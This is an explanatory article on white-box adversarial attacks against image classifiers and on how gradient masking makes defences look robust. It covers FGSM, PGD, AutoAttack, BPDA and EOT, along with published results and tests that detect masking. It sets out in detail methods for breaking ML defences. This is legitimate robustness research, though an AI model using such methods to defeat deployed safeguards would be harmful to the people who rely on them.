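# How network architecture affects gradient masking and the success of white-box adversarial attacks

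## What does a white-box attack need from a network?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a photograph, the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. Attacks on spam filters and other simple classifiers are older, but those on neural networks for images date only from 2013, as Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa recount in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024). Before then, many people expected complex, non-linear models to be hard to attack.

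A white-box attack uses the network's architecture, weights and gradients to compute a change to the input. Most such attacks depend on the input gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel increases the network's error. Computing that gradient involves every part of the network, so the choice of parts affects how well the attack works. Some choices reduce the number of adversarial examples, while others make the gradient less useful for finding them without removing them. Researchers call this second effect gradient masking.

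### The classifier and the attacker

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the network predicts the class with the highest one. To train or attack the network one also needs a single number for how wrong it is on an input whose true class is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

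L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.1 it is about 2.3.

The attacker may add a perturbation δ to the input, but only within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed under a stated norm. Under the L∞ norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, ε limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Most of the numbers reported in this field come from three image datasets, each with a customary L∞ budget on pixel values between 0 and 1: MNIST (handwritten digits, ε = 0.3), CIFAR-10 (colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, ε = 8/255) and ImageNet (larger photographs, ε = 4/255). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that real attackers need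 not respect any such limit, but argue that a network that fails under these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

They also ask every evaluation to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Boytsov and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of access. A black-box attacker sees only the output probabilities. A gradient attacker can also request input gradients. An attacker with full access also knows the architecture and weights, and lacks only the random numbers that some models draw when they run. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses the current, broad sense of white-box access, which includes the defence mechanism itself. The difference between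 the second and third levels matters a good deal because an off-the-shelf attack program requests gradients and follows them, whereas a person who has read the architecture can notice that one component ruins the gradient and work around it.

### The input gradient

Training a network uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the input, using the same backpropagation software. Suppose the network has n layers, with a₀ = x, aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), and aₙ the logits. The chain rule then gives

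∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂aₙ · ∂aₙ/∂aₙ₋₁ · … · ∂a₂/∂a₁ · ∂a₁/∂x

The first factor comes from the softmax and the loss. Every later factor is a matrix of how each output of one layer responds to each of its inputs. Convolutions, normalisation layers and activation functions each contribute one. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) write out the same product for networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Each factor then becomes 1 plus the derivative of the bypassed layers.

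Because the factors in the gradient multiply, one of them can affect the whole product. If each factor is a single number, ten factors of 0.5 shrink the gradient about a thousandfold, and a single factor of zero makes it zero, whatever the other nine are.

### One step, then many

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

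x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This attack moves each pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry, and ignores the entry's size. A gradient that is uniformly a thousand times too small therefore doesn't weaken the attack unless the computer rounds it to zero, but wrong signs weaken it immediately because they move pixels in the wrong direction.

A linear classifier shows why this works. Let the score be s = w·x, with a positive score meaning class A, and take four pixels x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6) with weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2). The score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the answer is A. The gradient of the score with respect to x is w. To lower the score with ε = 0.05, the attacker moves each pixel by 0.05 against the sign of its weight, which gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65) and a new score of −0.1, so the answer is no longer A. Each pixel lowers the score by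 0.05 times the absolute value of its weight, and the total shift of ε · Σ|wᵢ| = 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 is the largest possible when no pixel can change by more than 0.05.

The sum grows with the number of pixels while ε stays fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If every weight had magnitude 0.1, a perturbation with ε = 8/255 could shift the score by about 9.6. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.17, since most contributions cancel. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM gives the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 against a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

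They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. Later evidence suggests that this is not the full explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the FGSM direction crosses significantly more of these pieces than a random direction does. The gradient computed at the starting point therefore stops being accurate partway through the step, and the natural remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

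Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with an L∞ budget, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient there and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back into the allowed region: clip any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range of brightness.
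4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

One iteration of projected gradient descent (PGD) is xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))). Despite the "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker with only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up well on their own networks, but nothing in the algorithm guarantees that a differently built network will produce losses that cluster this way.

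### Adversarial training

The same attack can also be used for training. Adversarial training replaces the training images with adversarial examples computed against the current network, and adjusts the weights to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as choosing the weights that minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum loss an attacker can reach within the budget. PGD approximates this maximum. A weak attack during training can produce a weak defence. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to classify those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters, since small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained against seven-step PGD classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8%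 under twenty-step PGD.

### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who cannot obtain a gradient, or does not trust it, can estimate one from the network's outputs. The method of finite differences nudges one input value up by a small h, then down by h, and divides the difference in loss by 2h:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This costs two queries per input value. For a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts the bill at 240,000 queries for a single gradient. The attack in *ZOO* (2017) showed that rough estimates are good enough, which opens the way to economies. Boytsov and colleagues nudge whole blocks of pixels together. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, use a method called SPSA, which nudges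 every pixel at once in a random pattern of ups and downs, needs two queries per pattern, and averages over many patterns. These methods measure the change in loss across a real distance, so they can pick up a slope where the exact derivative at a point is useless.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of gradients. It begins by covering the image with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε in every colour channel. Then it picks a square patch at a random position, shifts the whole patch to +ε or −ε in each channel, and queries the network. If the change narrows the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, the attack keeps it; otherwise it discards the change and tries another patch. The patches shrink on a fixed schedule. Squares suit convolutional filters, which also process small square regions. On ResNet-50,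 a standard ImageNet network, scattering the same number of changed pixels at random raised the average number of queries from 73 to 339. With ε = 0.05, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image the network had classified correctly.

Square Attack sometimes beats attacks that use the gradient, even though its procedure is crude. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network adversarially trained under the L∞ norm, attacking it under the L2 norm with a budget of 2.5. PGD, which uses the gradient, left 36.0% of test images correctly classified after 100 restarts, while Square Attack left 2.4%.

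### AutoAttack

Results like that one argue for running several different attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, packaged four of them, with all settings fixed, under the name AutoAttack:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves whenever fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or when progress has stalled; the search then resumes from the best point so far.
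- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search on a loss built from differences between logits, aiming in turn at nine wrong classes.
- Targeted FAB uses gradients of the logits to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack runs with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains why the worst case must be taken image by image. Suppose two attacks fool a network on opposite halves of the test images. Reporting only the better attack gives an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image would reduce it to 0%.

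Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Across the models trained for L∞ robustness, the automatic step size lowered average accuracy by less than one point compared with the best fixed step on cross-entropy, while changing the loss lowered it by more than five. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

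### A failed attack gives only an upper bound

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Because it is an average, it can hide inputs that are much easier to attack. Jung and Szyller deliberately mislabeled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing ones likely to lie near a boundary between classes, and adversarially trained the network. They then attacked those images to make the network predict the original labels. Standard robust accuracy had barely changed, but the attack succeeded on 91.10% of the images whose wrong label the network had learned, compared with 36.82% of ordinary images under the same attack budget.

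The more serious limitation is that an attack can prove an image vulnerable but not robust, because a stronger attack may succeed where this one failed. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the two the model's "obscurity" to the attack, and showed that it can be large. A defence that cleans images before classifying them scored 75% on ImageNet in its original evaluation and 0% under their stronger attack. One model that Croce and Hein tested kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0% under targeted APGD-DLR, although both are gradient-based white-box attacks and used the same budget.

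Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one MNIST model in the same study, accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96% and a formal verification method guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies within a 0.64-point range. Such cases are rare; in 2019 Carlini and colleagues noted that verifying even modestly sized networks was often computationally infeasible. Without a proof, a new architecture's higher score under PGD is only a higher upper bound, and its true robust accuracy may be no better.

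## What is gradient masking, and how does it differ from robustness?

High accuracy under a PGD attack can mean that a network has few adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, or that it has many but gradient masking prevents the attack from finding them.

### Origin of the term

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their simplest example is to replace a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. The answer stays constant until a different training example becomes the nearest, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, but a small change to the input can still alter the answer.

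A transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on one model and applies them to another, can get round gradient masking. In one test, researchers attacked an MNIST network protected by defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients around training images. They queried the network for labels, trained an ordinary network on those labels as a substitute, and ran FGSM on the substitute. The defence held when they ran FGSM on the distilled network itself, but examples from the substitute fooled it at every distillation setting they tried.

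Papernot and colleagues also tested networks they had trained on FGSM examples. With a training budget of 0.15 and an attack budget of 0.3, FGSM on the network itself fooled it on 10.12% of images, while examples from the substitute fooled it on 38.54%. With a training budget of 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that resistance to very small changes can be only masking, and that defences should target larger, finite changes. The low rates with the 0.3 training budget probably overstate the network's robustness, since Mądry and colleagues later found that training on large-budget FGSM examples gave no resistance to PGD.

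*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines gradient masking more broadly, as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to attack algorithms, whether or not the defender intends it. The gradient may be too small, too noisy or wrong in direction, or the curvature may vary so much between directions that no single step size suits them all.

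### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, picked out the cases in which a defence masks gradients by construction, as opposed to networks that learn to do so in training. They called these obfuscated gradients and described three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. The usual cause is a non-differentiable operation, such as rounding, or numerical instability. The type also includes differentiable operations whose gradient, when followed, fails to maximise the loss.
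- Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the network or the input at random on every run. A gradient from one run may be wrong for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come mostly from defences that run a network many times over, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain rule then multiplies so many factors that the product becomes uselessly small or large.

Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class, also masks gradients, and *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) treats it as a new category of masking. Masking can also occur in networks without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that floating-point arithmetic causes zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on voting datasets.

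Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

| Defence | What it does | Type of obfuscation | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
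| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags suspicious inputs by their distances to neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Sets some of the network's internal values to zero at random | Stochastic | 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
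| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards higher probability under a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar output of an image generator | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Trains on PGD examples | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples computed on an earlier model | None | 15% |

The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. Where designers also combined their defence with adversarial training, the figure is for the defence alone. The 0.1% for stochastic activation pruning comes from *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), which corrects an error in Carlini's 2018 copy of the defence.

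Many of the defenses' designers had originally claimed much higher accuracy. PixelDefend's designers reported 46% on CIFAR-10, and the designers of random resizing reported 32.8% on ImageNet under their strongest attack. Only the two forms of adversarial training, which don't obfuscate gradients, still reached the accuracy their designers had claimed.

### Masking as a gap between two accuracies

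"Useful gradient" is a vague phrase, and a measurable version helps. For a fixed set of images and a fixed budget, let

masking gap = accuracy under gradient attacks − accuracy under the best known attack

Here "gradient attacks" means attacks such as PGD that follow the network's own input gradient. The best known attack may use any method. The gap is close to what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity, except that their definition uses the best possible attack rather than the best known one.

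The measured gap therefore depends on the attacks available. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own gradient-based attack. Adversarial examples from another network reduced this to 67%, a gap of 13 points. An attack that Athalye and colleagues built for this defense reduced accuracy to 30%, which widened the gap to 50 points although the network had not changed. That 30% is also below the 47% that adversarial training alone kept, because training against a weak attack gave the network little protection against stronger ones.

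Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found the same pattern in thirteen newer defences. Nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence, but Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences using existing techniques. A gap of zero may therefore only mean that nobody has yet attacked the network well.

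A large drop in accuracy isn't always a sign of masking. The image-cleaning defence that fell from 75% to 0% under Uesato and colleagues' attack had a usable gradient. Its designers had computed adversarial examples on the undefended network and transferred them to the defended one, but plain PGD on the whole system was enough to break it. With adversarial training, by contrast, Uesato and colleagues measured similar accuracy under a gradient attack (47%) and under SPSA, their gradient-free method (51%). SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

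Researchers still use comparisons of this kind. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA with PGD on classifiers that work by measuring similarity to training examples, and reports masking in only one of them. Its SPSA attack averages only 16 or 32 random patterns per gradient estimate, so its failure to beat PGD on the other classifiers is fairly weak evidence that they are free of masking. Researchers have also built more elaborate diagnostic tests around the same comparison. The gap between the two attacks can be larger or smaller, which fits the argument of *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) that masking is a matter of degree.

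### An exact gradient can be useless

It is tempting to suppose that masking needs a broken or missing derivative. A one-dimensional example shows otherwise. Suppose the input is a single number x and the loss is

L(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The function is smooth everywhere. It rises by 1 for each unit of x, with a ripple of height 0.01 on top. Its derivative is

L′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x)

Differentiating the ripple multiplies its height by its frequency, so a height of 0.01 becomes a slope of up to 10, much larger than the overall slope of 1. The derivative therefore ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative wherever cos(1000x) is below −0.1, which is about 47% of all points. An attacker who uses only the sign of the gradient does little better than a random guess.

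At x = 0.00314, the slope is close to −9. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM moves down to −0.097 and lowers the loss from 0.003 to −0.102, while the opposite move would have raised it to 0.108. PGD with very short steps also misses that higher loss. The ripple's crests are 0.0063 apart, so the attack stops at the nearest one, gaining at most about 0.023. Random restarts would help here, because one of them would probably land near the top of the range. With thousands of pixels, a restart would need a good starting value for every pixel at once.

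Now compare the loss at two separate points:

(L(x + 0.1) − L(x)) / 0.1

Over that distance, the underlying slope contributes 0.1 to the difference in loss and the ripple contributes at most 0.02, so the estimate must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. For this particular ripple, it lies between 0.95 and 1.05. The finite difference is therefore close to the underlying slope, even though the exact derivative often has the wrong sign. With a step of 0.00001, far shorter than the ripple, the finite difference would almost equal the exact derivative and be just as useless. Uesato and colleagues checked adversarially trained networks with SPSA because the networks' loss surfaces might be uneven in this way.

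### Small gradients and flat losses

Real robustness can also produce small gradients, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse. Under an L∞ budget, if the loss is continuous and made of smooth pieces, it can rise by no more than

ε × the largest value of Σ|∂L/∂xᵢ| anywhere in the allowed region

Suppose the sum never exceeds 5 and ε is 8/255. The loss can then rise by at most 0.16. If the network classifies an image correctly with probability 0.9, that probability stays at or above 0.77 for every perturbation within the budget, so no adversarial example exists there. The network is truly insensitive to these perturbations, because the loss stays nearly flat for all of them.

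The important word is "anywhere". A masked network may have tiny gradients at every point where the attacker happens to look and still have a loss that rises steeply in between. Goodfellow gives a staircase as an example. Before passing an image to an ordinary, vulnerable network, apply

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

to each pixel, where "ceil" rounds up to the next whole number. This reduces the image to 8-bit precision, so the network works almost exactly as before. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and the input gradient becomes zero almost everywhere. CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from the size of gradients at randomly sampled points, would treat the network's output as constant and rate it as highly robust. Replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp makes the function continuous without solving the problem, because narrow enough ramps will nearly always escape the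 sample.

A network can mask its gradients even when they are large. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an ImageNet network that had been trained against a single-step attack. Such training can lead a network either to lower the loss throughout the allowed region or to bend the loss surface near each image so that a single step produces a weak adversarial example. This network had done the latter. Its loss surface was steeper around the images than that of the same architecture after standard training, with an average gradient norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10. But following its gradient was less effective than using examples from a different, undefended network. A single-step attack on the network itself caused 26.6% errors, while the transferred examples caused 36.3%.

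*Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. For one of them, replacing the true gradient with random noise made little difference to the result, which suggests the attack had been getting almost no information from the gradient.

### Approximating the backward pass

If one part of a network ruins the gradient, the attacker can leave that part out of the gradient calculation. This is the idea behind backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced for shattered gradients. Let fᵢ be the troublesome layer, and let g be a smooth function that gives roughly the same output. One iteration goes as follows:

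1. Run the input forwards through the real network, including fᵢ, and compute the loss.
2. Go backwards through the layers with the chain rule. On reaching fᵢ, use the derivative of g instead.
3. Take an ordinary PGD step with the resulting gradient.
4. Run the real network again on the new input and repeat.

Many defences clean or re-encode an image without changing its appearance much. For these, the simplest stand-in is the identity function g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1. Suppose a defence rounds x to the nearest 0.1 and the rest of the network computes a loss of 4u² from the rounded value u. At x = 0.53, u is 0.5 and the loss is 1. The true derivative is zero, because a tiny change in x does not alter u. BPDA treats the derivative of the rounding step as 1, so its gradient is the derivative of 4u² at u = 0.5, which is 4. The attacker therefore increases x. A step to 0.57 changes u to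 0.6 and raises the real loss to 1.44.

The forward pass must keep the real layer, because the attack depends on the real network's output at each new point. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack on PixelDefend stopped working and the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective. BPDA also tends to need more iterations than an ordinary attack, because every step is slightly wrong.

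BPDA computes gradients by replacing a defence's non-differentiable step with a differentiable stand-in, and the size of the resulting error depends on the stand-in. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tested this in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) on BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations. They used only differentiable transformations so that they could compare BPDA with the exact gradient. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, attacks using the exact gradient reduced accuracy from 87% to 26%. BPDA reduced it only to 65% when the stand-ins were small neural networks trained to imitate most of the transformations. Using the identity function instead made the attack stronger, reducing accuracy to 41%.

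They suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of a stand-in network depended only on input pixels within about 11 positions, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moves parts of the image much further. The stand-ins were also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. Finally, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient. Dhillon and Carlini similarly warn that careless use of BPDA often makes an attack worse.

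Athalye and colleagues proposed a different technique, reparameterisation, for defences that clean an image through a long optimisation loop. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), choosing a differentiable h whose outputs the cleaning step should leave unchanged, and then searches over z, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop. This works against Defense-GAN in theory, because its image generator can produce adversarial examples. In practice, the defence's imperfect search altered those images too. The attackers used BPDA instead and succeeded on only 45% of images, so the case study counts the attack on Defense-GAN as a partial success.

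### Averaging over randomness

Attacking a randomised defence requires a different method. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) had developed one, expectation over transformation (EOT), for physical objects, which a camera may capture from any angle and in any light. EOT searches for one perturbation that works on average over a chosen range of transformations. They used it to design a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

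Against a random classifier, let r stand for the random choices in one run. At each step the attacker makes n independent draws of r, computes the input gradient for each, and averages them:

∇ₓ E[L(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(x, rⱼ)

After a PGD step in this direction, the attacker makes new draws. The designers of random resizing and padding had attacked their own defence using a small fixed set of patterns, and the perturbations overfitted to that set. With fresh draws at every step, Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times it was tested.

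EOT can fail when the gradients it averages vary too much between draws. The noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a random-transformation defence to be as robust as possible, and standard EOT left it with 70.8% accuracy. Their improved attack left 6.3%. It averaged the logits over the draws before computing the loss, used a loss linear in the logits, gave more weight to gradients through skip connections, and combined past steps to smooth out the noise. AutoAttack with EOT left 85.5%, partly because it usually stops as soon as an image is misclassified, and a random model may misclassify an image on a single draw by chance.

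Averaging also can't fix a gradient that is wrong in every draw. Stochastic activation pruning is the clearest case. The 2018 attack used EOT, but Carlini's copy of the defence had omitted a step in which the network averages its output over many runs. When Dhillon and Carlini restored the step, using 100 runs, fewer than half of the targeted attacks succeeded, even after more than 10,000 iterations. Adversarial examples from the undefended network worked 70% of the time, which strongly suggested masking. They therefore kept the random pruning in the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass, which is a form of BPDA, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

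When a defence is both random and non-differentiable, attackers combine the two methods by applying BPDA to each random draw and averaging the gradients. *Stochastic Security* (2020) called this the strongest known attack on defences that process the input before classification. The attack needs a lot of computing resources against recent defences that use diffusion models to remove noise from images in many steps. *DRIFT* (2025) reports no result for one such defence under the combined attack, because computing the full gradients needed more memory than the hardware had.

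Even a good estimate of the average gradient may not be enough to attack such defences. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the average (EOT) gradient agrees with the gradient of a particular run only slightly better than the gradients of two separate runs agree with each other. The attack then behaves much like a transfer attack from one set of random choices to another. Some of the remaining accuracy may be genuine if the attacker gets a single attempt and cannot predict the random choices, but an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one run in which the defence fails. The gradient code can also contain errors. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites a finding that the pipelines of diffusion-based defences yield incorrect gradients. It also notes that no single procedure yet handles deterministic models, random models,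 multimodal models and AI agents.

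## How is gradient masking detected?

No test measures gradient masking directly, because that would require knowing the best possible attack. Researchers instead compare attacks whose order of strength they know in advance. An attacker with a larger perturbation budget, more steps or more knowledge has every option that a weaker attacker has, so it should never do worse. If it does, something other than robustness is stopping the attack. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with an unlimited budget don't always succeed, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. They warned that the list might not cover every case. A year later, Carlini and colleagues included these checks in a much longer checklist, which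 they described as neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Changing the budget

One test for gradient masking is to rerun the attack with no limit on the perturbation. This attack should succeed on every image, because it can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Even an L∞ budget of half the brightness range is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, so that the network can only guess. If the network still classifies any image correctly under the unlimited attack, the attack has missed adversarial examples that must exist.

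It is less clear what an image surviving an attack with no perturbation limit implies about results at the normal limit. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran two AutoAttack components without a limit on six published robust models, using ten images for each. The attacks failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and on all ten for one model. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong. The robustness claims cover only the region within 8/255 of the image, and the loss can behave well there even if an attack gets stuck in a flat region much farther away.

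Accuracy should fall steadily as the attack budget grows from its normal size to unlimited. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a typical healthy curve, with accuracy of 43.65% at 8/255, 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and zero at 64/255. *Keep It Real*, the study of compression defences, reports a nearly flat curve, which suggests masking. With a compression network called Hyperprior, accuracy was 79.20% without an attack and 79.06%, 78.92%, 79.18% and 77.84% as the budget rose from 2/255 to 16/255.

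The same study argues that if attacks succeed against a model at large perturbation budgets, its resistance at small budgets is probably due to robustness rather than gradient masking, because the budget changes only the size of the region the attacker searches. This is weak evidence, because a gradient only loosely related to the right direction may be good enough to find an adversarial example in a large region but useless in a small one.

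An accuracy curve that falls smoothly as perturbations grow can also greatly overstate robustness. *DRIFT* proposes a defence that puts one of four small trained filters, chosen at random on each run, in front of an ImageNet classifier. Under a PGD attack that computes gradients without the filters, accuracy falls smoothly from 74.66% at 4/255 to 68.25% at 8/255 and 58.62% at 20/255. When PGD differentiates through the filters and averages 20 gradients per step, accuracy at 8/255 is only 18.47%.

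The test can even be set up so that it can't fail. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, requires the loss to rise with the budget. The loss it checks at each budget is the highest found at that budget or any smaller one, so it can never fall as the budget grows. The paper reports that all 50 evaluations pass. In the separate PGD runs behind these figures, which it also reports, the loss rose steadily in only 35 of 40 distinct cases.

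### Comparing one attack with another

PGD should beat FGSM because it can correct its direction after every step. If FGSM does better, PGD has probably stopped at a small local peak, as it did on the rippled sine loss in the previous section. A badly chosen step size produces the same result, since ten steps of one twentieth of the budget can cover at most half of it. The pixel-reweighting paper reports 76.31% accuracy after one PGD step and 43.65% after twenty. However, a single PGD step normally covers only part of the budget, so FGSM at full budget would have been a fairer comparison.

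White-box attacks should also beat attacks that only query the network or transfer examples from another one. Carlini and colleagues advise making this comparison image by image. There should be very few images on which a gradient attack fails and a gradient-free one succeeds. Hyperprior fails this kind of test. PGD through the whole system left 78.84% accuracy at 4/255, while examples computed on the classifier alone, ignoring the defence, left 48.76%. BPDA then confirmed the masking by reducing accuracy to 10.94% with the identity function standing in for the compression, and to 0.98% with a network trained to imitate it.

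Comparing a white-box attack with a query-only attack can miss gradient masking if the query-only attack is weak. According to Carlini and colleagues, query-only attacks do poorly against randomised models, and rounding a network's output probabilities can defeat those that rely on small changes in confidence. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend also trying an attack that uses only the predicted label, such as the Boundary Attack, which moves along the border between two classes and needs many more queries.

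The settings of the comparison attack also matter. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* uses few random patterns and also limits SPSA's nudges to at most 0.001, so its estimates average out only very small-scale variations in the loss.

Transfer attacks need a substitute that resembles the target. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that a spiking object detector, whose units send pulses, does not mask its gradients, because white-box attacks affect it while transferred examples hardly do. This would be good evidence if the substitute worked in a similar way to the detector, but otherwise the transferred examples might have failed just because the two models differ. The paper leaves query-only attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work.

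Random noise is the weakest attack to compare with PGD. If it finds adversarial examples where PGD found none, PGD is failing badly. But adversarial examples are usually so rare among random points that finding none is only weak evidence against gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 samples per image, and Carlini and colleagues at least 10,000. The pixel-reweighting paper used 100, which would miss adversarial examples about 90% of the time if one point in a thousand were adversarial.

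### More steps, restarts and draws

Stopping an attack too early makes a network look more robust than it is, so Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of iterations doesn't raise the success rate. *Keep It Real* also tests CRDR, another compression network, which in its most realistic setting generates plausible detail to replace what compression removed. In that setting, its accuracy under PGD at 4/255 fell from 36.10% after 10 steps to 23.30% after 50, 19.94% after 200 and 19.22% after 400. Most of the study's other results use 10 steps.

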